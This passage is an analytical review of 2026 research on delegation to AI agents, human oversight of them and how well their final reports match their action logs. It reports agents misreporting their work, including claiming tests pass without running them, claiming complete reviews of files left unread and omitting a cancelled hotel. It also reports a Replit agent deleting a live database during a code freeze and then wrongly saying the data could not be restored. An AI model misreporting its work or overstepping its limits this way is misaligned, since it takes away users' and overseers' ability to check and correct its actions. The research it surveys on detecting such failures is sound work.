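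An ideal experiment would give people the same task and model and randomly assign them to a chat assistant or an agent. The large studies of real use instead compare people who chose their own product.

### One model in two products

Anthropic made the most useful comparison in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It sorted conversations by what they produced, such as an email, a translation or a script. It then compared those in Claude Code, its coding agent, with those in its chat assistant and in Cowork, its agent for other work. A model rated how much each conversation left for Claude to decide, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). A translation scores low because the original text determines most of the answer, whereas a website leaves many choices open. Anthropic calls this autonomy, but it is closer to delegation.

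Claude had more latitude in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points, equivalent to 37 sessions in every 100 moving up one level. For scripts and code snippets, it was 0.53. About two-thirds of the overall gap arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task, and the rest because they used Claude Code to produce different things. For example, people made similar requests for blog posts in both places, but the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. A user who goes through 13 rounds has seen the post develop and probably rejected a few versions.

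The choice of model accounts for some of the gap. Opus, the most capable model family in the comparison, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of the others. Among conversations with the less capable Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 remained, and Anthropic concluded that the product likely matters more than the model.

That is fair as an account of the gap, but the model may matter more than it suggests. Assume that the product adds 0.26 whichever model is running, and that Opus adds a fixed amount *d* in either product. Opus's share of sessions is 44 percentage points higher in Claude Code, so

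0.26 + 0.44*d* = 0.37,

which gives *d* = 0.25. On these assumptions, moving everyone from Sonnet to Opus would go with nearly as large a rise in latitude as moving everyone from chat and Cowork to Claude Code. The calculation is crude. It treats every model other than Opus as if it were Sonnet, and people may pick Opus for jobs that are open-ended anyway.

The 0.26 gap attributed to the product may also be partly due to the user. A person who writes blog posts in a coding tool is probably a programmer, and may already have saved instructions and a habit of delegating. However, grouping Cowork with chat presumably makes the gap smaller than it would be with chat alone, because Cowork is itself an agent.

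Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has a similar pair of products in Search, which answers questions, and Computer, which carries out tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) matched sessions in the two products that opened with nearly identical requests. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for Search, and a larger share of its users' follow-up messages asked it to check or extend the work. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the four authors work for the company and that the comparison includes no competing product. Who measured the difference is unlikely to explain one that large, but working time doesn't measure how many choices the user gave up.

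Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared three groups of people with access to both ChatGPT and Codex. They argue that if capability alone decided how people use agents, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. In June 2026 it looked very different:

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of the text generated | Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week |
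|---|---|---|---|
| People with individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% | 63.9% |
| People with organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% | 10.7% |

OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, get training and know the systems well, which probably explains much of this. In the company's legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share rose from close to zero in January to about 20% by early April, and then to 75% within a month, during an internal push to adopt the tool.

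However, Johnston and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that model capability matters. They had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Over those months, models improved and users got better at assigning work, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

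### What changes with experience

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic examined how use of Claude Code varies with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions had the agent's actions approved automatically, with no manual checks, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

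The experienced users in the first comparison were unusually active. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study was published had averaged about five a day. People who like to let an agent work on its own may be more likely to use it that much, so experience may have changed users' behaviour less than the figures suggest. Some of the rise may also come from users changing Claude Code's default setting, which at the time required them to approve each action.

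The default has since moved the other way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in a mode where an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Letting Claude Code run without asking is now a weaker sign of trust, because a user may never have opened the settings. But if people who kept the same model suddenly began handing over more in the week of the switch, the product would be the likely cause.

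Anthropic also cites the smooth growth of the longest turns as evidence against a purely technical explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. If capability alone determined autonomy, we would expect the longest turns to jump in length with each new model. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people may take weeks to find out what a new model can do, and that would smooth out the jumps.

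Among customers' own agents, a person had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures, like the overall 73%, are upper limits. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

### Who decides what

A user can be present throughout a session and decide very little, so Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files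 to change and which commands to run.

By that division, the employee planned her trip, because she set the dates and the budget, and the agent executed it. Choosing the non-refundable ticket and the hotel forty minutes away would probably both count as execution. So a user can make most of the planning decisions and still miss the choices she would have cared about. The 70% may also be too high, because the model worked from transcripts, which may not show choices the agent never mentioned.

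Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Prompts from users whom the model rated as novices at the task led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while those from experts led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Some of this difference arises because experts do different work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-level expertise scale was still associated with 9% more actions. This compounds to about 41% more actions for experts than for novices, compared with 140% before these controls.

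So the users who get the most actions out of each instruction are often the ones best able to judge the result. Sessions also succeeded more often if the user had some expertise. When success required strict evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of novice sessions qualified, compared with 28% to 33% of those rated intermediate or higher. But the expertise ratings may not be independent of how the session went. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than Claude correcting the user, so a bad session could lower the user's rating.

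The study uses Claude models throughout to judge sessions with Claude. It also leaves out automated runs, in which another program starts Claude Code and there may be no user present.

### Giving up oversight or changing its form

These figures may mean that people get used to agents and stop watching them. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, supports this reading. It found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved their actions without close review more often. This held in 48 of 77 combinations of an activity and a type of action, and more autonomy was not linked to greater use of any safeguard. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Claude Code users have also been switching off checks themselves. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions by summer 2026 started in a mode that bypasses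 permission requests.

Anthropic favors another explanation, that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. In this account, new users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's main evidence is that interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns.

That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Longer turns also leave more time for an interruption. If new users' turns contained five actions and experienced users' turns contained 12, as they did for the novices and experts, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. Among Anthropic's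 staff, interventions per session did fall, from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been watching less, or they may have had less to correct.

Users' refusals are better evidence for the second reading. According to Anthropic, they approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to take single actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Many people evidently look closely at what an agent intends to do, which fits with their making most of the planning decisions. Anthropic's own experiment suggests that people catch few dangerous commands when approving single actions. If users were approving these requests out of habit, they lost little oversight by switching them off.

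*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the company, using nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. After roughly 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, and this share hardly changed when the agent wrote nearly all the code. These developers hadn't stopped paying attention, though they were early adopters who knew that their sessions would be public. Most of their objections came after the agent had finished a turn, which is soon enough to fix draft code but too late to stop a payment.

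Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. This conflicts with Anthropic's February report, which found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The two teams had different users and may have counted questions differently. The disagreement matters because users can learn from an agent's question something they didn't know to ask about. In Anthropic's data, 35% of the stops Claude initiated were to offer a choice between approaches, which the employee's agent never did.

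Experienced programmers seem mostly to have changed how they oversee agents, rather than stopped overseeing them. But people can step in only if they notice that something has gone wrong. The employee might have stopped the agent if she had seen it cancel her hotel, but probably not when it bought the ticket. She also has no equivalent of the tests that programmers can run. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower, or take another form, for work that takes as much expertise to check as to do. Even software practitioners don't watch agents consistently. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), their attention varied with risk, complexity, trust and time pressure, and several said they skipped or gave up on agents' displayed reasoning because there was too much of it or it took too long.

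### Latitude and knowledge

None of these usage studies tested what people knew about the work afterwards. A user can have Claude write a blog post from one prompt and then read every line, or go through 13 rounds without taking much in. Users who give Claude more latitude are more likely to miss a choice it made, but we can only infer from these studies that they did.

The closest thing to a measurement is a survey in the June 2026 Economic Index, which linked answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. Of these, 68% said they learn more with AI, and the figure was roughly the same among those who delegated most. This is only limited reassurance, because people often misjudge their own understanding. The students who built websites, for example, preferred the coding agent even though it left them understanding less. Anthropic accepts that skills can erode while people report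 learning more. The survey's respondents were fairly regular users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so they may also be better than most people at following what an agent does.

Learning in general is different from knowing what an agent did in a particular session. Anthropic could measure that knowledge by asking users right after a session which choices Claude had made for them, and comparing their answers with the decisions its classifier finds in the transcript.

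## Whether an agent's report matches what it did

Most users would have to rely on an agent's final summary to say which choices it had made for them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with software developers who relied on summaries and spot checks rather than full traces. The paper then measures how much of an agent's work such a summary contains.

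Besides the action log, a run can leave two records written by the model. The *stated plan* is the agent's description of what it is going to do, in prose or as a task list, and the *self-report* is its final message to the user. The log can serve as a check on both because the harness, rather than the model, writes it.

### How much a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, the collection of sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. Their version contained 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. A language model split each self-report into separate claims. Simple rules then matched a claim to an action if it named a file or command, and the model tried to match the rest. *Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim matched:

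omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions in the log).

It averaged 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so a typical report referred to about one action in eleven.

They also gave the model a report without the log and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored each list with *F*₁, which combines precision (the share of the list that is correct) and recall (the share of the log that the list covers). The average score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. They didn't run this test with people.

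These numbers sound worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so omission in a session with those median values can't fall below 1 − 4/59 = 0.93, however good the report is. "I renamed the function in all twelve files" would count as mentioning one edit and omitting eleven. Omission therefore mostly measures how much shorter reports are than logs, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich partly acknowledge.

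The omission rate hardly depended on how the work turned out. It was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Because nearly all reports are sparse, a user can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign.

### The conference trip, measured

Suppose the employee's agent had begun by stating a plan to read the conference page, search for flights and hotels, reserve a hotel, buy the ticket and pay the registration fee. Suppose it had also written a fuller report at the end: "I compared the options, reserved a hotel, bought your flight and paid the registration fee." It took ten actions, including its hotel searches.

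| Step | What the agent did | Type | Matching claim in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the dates in the calendar | Read | None |
| 2 | Searched for flights | Search | "compared the options" |
| 3 | Bought the non-refundable ticket | Pay | "bought your flight" |
| 4 | Searched for hotels | Search | None |
| 5 | Reserved the conference hotel | Reserve | None |
| 6 | Opened the registration page | Read | None |
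| 7 | Cancelled the conference hotel | Cancel | None |
| 8 | Searched for cheaper hotels | Search | None |
| 9 | Reserved the distant hotel | Reserve | "reserved a hotel" |
| 10 | Paid the registration fee | Pay | "paid the registration fee" |

The report's claims match four of the ten actions, so omission is 0.6. A reader could infer one search, one reservation and two payments from them. All four are correct, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.4, which gives *F*₁ = 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.57.

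*Divergence* measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Let *P*, *L* and *R* be the sequences of action types in the plan, the log and the report, and let LCS be the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Then

divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|,

where |*P*| is the number of planned steps. The plan is read, search, reserve, pay, pay. The log contains read, search, reserve and one payment in that order, but not two payments after a reservation, because the agent bought the ticket at step 3. Divergence is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Even this understates the departure. Only types count, so reading the calendar passes for reading the conference page, which the agent didn't open until step 6.

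*Repair* measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|.

The report's sequence is search, reserve, pay, pay. All four steps appear in that order in the plan, but only three do in the log, so repair is 4/4 − 3/4 = 0.25. Every claim in the report is true, but a reader would probably assume that the agent paid at the end, once it knew what everything cost. The agent had planned to do that but didn't.

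### Drift towards the plan

Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, repair, which ranges from −1 to 1, averaged 0.105 and had a median of zero. Reports were closer to the plan than to the log in only 39% of sessions. However, repair rose with divergence. In a regression, predicted repair was 0.77 higher when none of the plan was carried out than when all of it was. Reports tended to follow the log when the agent had kept to its plan, and to resemble the plan when the agent had abandoned it.

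Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this with Lucy Suchman's argument that people improvise much of what they do and later describe it as planned. They don't claim that agents intend to mislead anyone. A model might have learned in training to tell coherent stories, or it might use the plan as an outline for its summary.

Repair probably rises with divergence partly because of how the two are defined. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be above zero. More generally, if *d* planned steps are missing from the log or out of order, repair can't exceed *d*/|*R*|. In the trip, *d* is 1 and the report has four claims, so the highest possible score was 0.25. This limit rises with divergence, so repair could rise too even if agents never favoured their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled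 for the lengths of the three records, which barely changed the result but doesn't remove the limit. They could test for its effect by pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session and seeing how much of the increase remained.

### How often reports are wrong

A report can mention very little and still be accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure accuracy. When the rules couldn't settle whether the log supported a claim, they had the model judge it. Across both sets of verdicts, they counted 35.3% of claims as unsupported, but this part of the method failed its validation.

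When they judged 99 of the claims by hand, they found support for 36, whereas the model had found support for 66. The two agreed on 55 claims, and chance alone would have produced agreement on about 45. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore only

(0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185.

The model was also lenient. It accepted 37 claims that the human check rejected, and rejected only seven that the human check accepted. In one rejected case, an agent reported "All tests pass", although its commands had only searched the test files, not run them.

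Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rightly draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. The hand-checked claims can't supply a rate either, because the sample included only claims the rules couldn't settle and was chosen to cover each kind of verdict. The omission figure is less affected by the problem, since a lenient model would tend to match too many actions and so understate omission. The model did better at extracting plans. In their separate check, 138 of the 171 steps it extracted were in the text.

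In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work that preceded them, and another verified the results. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. The paper presents the 37% as a description of its sample, not an estimate for the whole collection. Its accuracy figures for an automated detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims the researchers could settle contradicted or went beyond the records.

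They also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though much of the work was often real. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more reassuring result: agents' descriptions of the code changes they submit are generally consistent with the code. On one measure of similarity in meaning, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93. But such a comparison wouldn't catch the deployment error, because the agent could have described its fix accurately and still been wrong about where it was running.

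Developers seem to object to misreporting less often than it happens. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or complained about its work. They found 16,118 episodes, of which 22.6% (about 3,640) involved an agent misreporting its own work, so at most 18% of sessions contained such an episode. The comparison with 37% of reports is loose, because the study included older sessions and other products, but developers can only complain about errors they notice. In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify that a task was completely finished, and the agent confirmed that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

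Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became less frequent. Misreporting accounted for 27% of episodes among command-line agents and 20% among agents built into code editors, and command-line sessions made up more of the later data. Within each group, the increase wasn't statistically significant, so the overall increase doesn't show that agents' reports got worse.

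An action log often can't show whether a task succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared the closing messages of simulated customer service agents with the final state of the system. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they claimed success nearly half the time. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. The chance of being checked may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Because most tasks succeeded, only about 6% of all 9,876 conversations ended with a false claim of success.

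### When leaving something out is a fault

A summary that mentioned every action would be another log, so leaving things out can't be a fault in itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure also counts every action equally. If the travel agent had added "I read your calendar" to its report, omission would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.5. Adding "I cancelled the conference hotel" would have had the same effect, though the employee would have cared much more about it. A report could also leave out the flexible ticket and still have zero omission, because choosing not to buy something isn't an action.

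An omission matters if the missing fact would have changed what the reader did next, or if leaving it out makes the rest of the report misleading. This depends partly on what the user asked for. Someone who asks for a bug fix probably doesn't care which files the agent read, but someone who asks for a review of every file does.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents running on 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in each model's context window, and a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

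| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It disclosed that it hadn't covered everything | 152 | 20% |
| It didn't mention the gap | 213 | 28% |
| It claimed to have covered everything | 409 | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues class both silence and false claims as misleading, which is reasonable here because a reader will assume the agent did the review she requested. After incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 59% of cases and never stayed silent, while Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 10% and stayed silent in 66%. Counting only false claims would make Grok look far more honest than it was.

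Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. The false claim removed the user's reason to check the unread files herself, though it didn't cause the agent to miss anything.

Yang and colleagues warn that if training rewards agents only for avoiding false claims, it encourages them to leave things out, because they can avoid errors by saying less. They propose testing evaluators on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one hedged so heavily that it hides real progress. A good evaluator would prefer the accurate report to the other two. They haven't yet tested whether training on these evaluators' feedback would improve agents' reports.

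### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database covering 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies during a period when he had told it not to change anything. He then asked it what had happened.

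| What the agent told Lemkin | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database | Replit's chief executive confirmed that it had deleted data from it |
| It had destroyed every version, so he couldn't restore the data | He restored it |
| It had destroyed "months of work" | He had been building the app for about nine days, though some of the data may have been older |
| It had panicked when database queries returned nothing | No published evidence beyond the agent's own account |

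The second claim was the most dangerous because, according to SaaStr, it nearly prevented the recovery. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin, who discovered that "the rollback did work". He could have learned this sooner from Replit's quick-start guide, which, as The Stack points out, said that a rollback would also reverse database changes.

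Lemkin called the agent's behaviour lying, but the agent may have lacked the information to answer correctly. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". An agent that doesn't know whether a rollback will work should say so. If it confidently says "impossible" instead, the user can't tell whether it is mistaken or lying.

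Lemkin had also complained a day earlier that the agent was inventing data and misreporting a test. Those complaints are harder to assess because he didn't publish his full prompts or the full sequence of events. An action log would probably show whether the test ran. It would also show the command that deleted the database, but not whether the data could be recovered, which depended on Replit's backups. No log could show whether the agent panicked, and its description of panicking may be just a plausible story in response to an angry question.

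This misreport made things sound worse than they were, unlike most of those that Yang and colleagues collected. An agent's reports of failure need checking as much as its reports of success. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he later learned, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion instead of relying on it.

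## Whether people catch errors when they review an agent's work

Lemkin was at his keyboard when his agent reported that the data were gone, and he relied on that report. Most ways of overseeing an agent end with a person reading a prompt, plan, summary or trace and deciding whether to accept it. Asking users more often or keeping better records helps only if that person can spot mistakes.

Mitchell and Ghosh favoured semi-autonomous agents in 2025 but have since questioned how well people can use the control that such agents leave them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current agent products wear down the people who are supposed to oversee them.

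### How oversight could wear people down

Their argument starts with the user's workload. While trying to do her own job, she has to grant permissions, judge whether each step is appropriate and foresee its consequences. Doing this well would require reading far more text than she can. Passi has argued separately that the usual approach to transparency in agents is incompatible with effective oversight. According to the joint paper, developers build agents to display their own processing, when they should start from what a person can understand and pay attention to.

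People who keep getting approval prompts stop looking closely at what they approve, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Two well-known biases make this worse. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with a decision more readily if they see it before forming their own view.

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails and someone has to take over. She called this an irony of automation. An employee whose agent has booked all her travel for three years may no longer know what a flexible ticket normally costs. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents, and they also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, and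 tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

This position paper draws its evidence from other people's studies, and some of it is only loosely related to agents, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Researchers can test in an afternoon whether people miss errors in an agent's work, but to show that overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight, they would have to follow the same people for months or years.

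### What an approval rate shows

Companies that sell agents accept that approval fatigue is a problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both call it a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to cause it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that too many approval requests can make a system less safe.

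A high approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests to take single actions, but that could mean they were careless or that nearly all the requests were fine. Let *q* be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse and *h* the share of those that she catches, and suppose she never refuses a good one. Then

approval rate = 1 − *qh*.

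A reviewer approves 97% of requests if 3% are bad and she catches them all. She also approves 97% if 10% are bad and she catches three in ten, but then she lets through seven bad requests in every 100.

The same problem arises with plans. Engineers using a system called HULA approved 82% of the coding plans it generated for them, but *Waypoint* (2026) points out that approval alone doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed a plan. To measure *h*, researchers need to know in advance which items are bad.

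### When the process looks reasonable

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that operates a web browser and shows its user a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

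In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote that it had added three items to the basket. The participant read this and believed it, but the browser showed two.

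Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways of summarising it. In a new study, people judged finished answers, some of which were wrong.

| Summary | What it showed | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps in order | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
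| Specification | A checklist of requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing how well the agent carried out each one, so a flowchart from the employee's agent would have looked sensible too.

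For the third study, the team added the checklist and the assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, with about five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below are inferred from the published averages.

| | Old interface | New interface |
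|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Participants recognised the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. They made two more correct judgements with the new one, both on good answers that people had rejected with the old one. With the new interface, they recognised wrong answers faster but felt surer of the wrong answers they missed.

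With only 12 people, none of these differences is precise. The effect on accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, from a moderate loss to a large gain. The range for speed also includes zero, and the range for misplaced confidence only just excludes it. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account in the trace. If that account wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick, which may be why people felt so confident.

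This result is some evidence against the view that better records would solve most of the problem. The presentation improved a good deal while the agent, the task and the underlying record stayed the same, and people navigated the record faster but did not recognise more errors. A larger study might find a benefit. Replacing the agent's own account with an independent check of each requirement might also have helped more.

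### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a defect that made an automatic check fail, and one that passed the check despite a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the check before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that passing didn't guarantee the code was correct.

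One function was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task might not.

Participants readily identified the defects that made the check fail, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome.

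| What the participant did about a silent defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases. Their main difficulty was knowing what to test. In 34 of the 43 failures, they never got a result that would have shown them the defect. When they did get such a result, they fixed the code in 26 of 35 cases.

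According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control, and timely intervention. These participants could see all the code, change any of it and take as long as they liked before moving on, but many of them lacked knowledge of where this sort of code was likely to go wrong.

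They also didn't know they had missed anything. In 79% of the failures, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

Misplaced confidence matters because it affects what people do next. Suppose one in five of an agent's outputs has a silent defect, and a user's checks catch 39% of them. If she checks an output and finds nothing, the chance that it is defective is still

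(0.2 × 0.61) / (0.2 × 0.61 + 0.8) = 13%.

If she believed her checks caught 90% of defects, she would put the chance at about 2% and would probably see no reason to look again.

Some other measures were better indicators than confidence of whether participants had caught the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing it. On the tasks where they caught it, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Comparing different people's ratings of their own thoroughness revealed little about who caught defects, but participants tended to catch defects on the tasks where they rated themselves as more thorough than usual.

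The rate at which people caught errors ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% average depends on which defects were chosen and isn't a general rate. The exercises were also short, with nothing at stake. One participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious, but people at work may have less time and get no warning that tests are incomplete.

### Whether people get worse at overseeing

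People improved during the experiment, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had really turned out. They targeted their checks better and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. This supports an objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

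The improvement also came after the researchers had told participants which solutions had failed. Outside a laboratory, people often don't find out that something has failed. The employee won't learn that her ticket is non-refundable unless her meeting moves, and if it doesn't, the trip will look like a success.

Seeing an agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If the difference is real, more reliable agents will be harder to oversee in one respect, because their users will rarely have seen a recent failure that keeps them alert.

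Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's worry, since programming skill seems to help and people practise it less when an agent does the work. But comparing people of different ability doesn't show that anyone's skill has declined. In interviews before the experiment, one person said that their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. These studies offer little other evidence about decline, because each was too short to observe it.

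### Watching while the agent works

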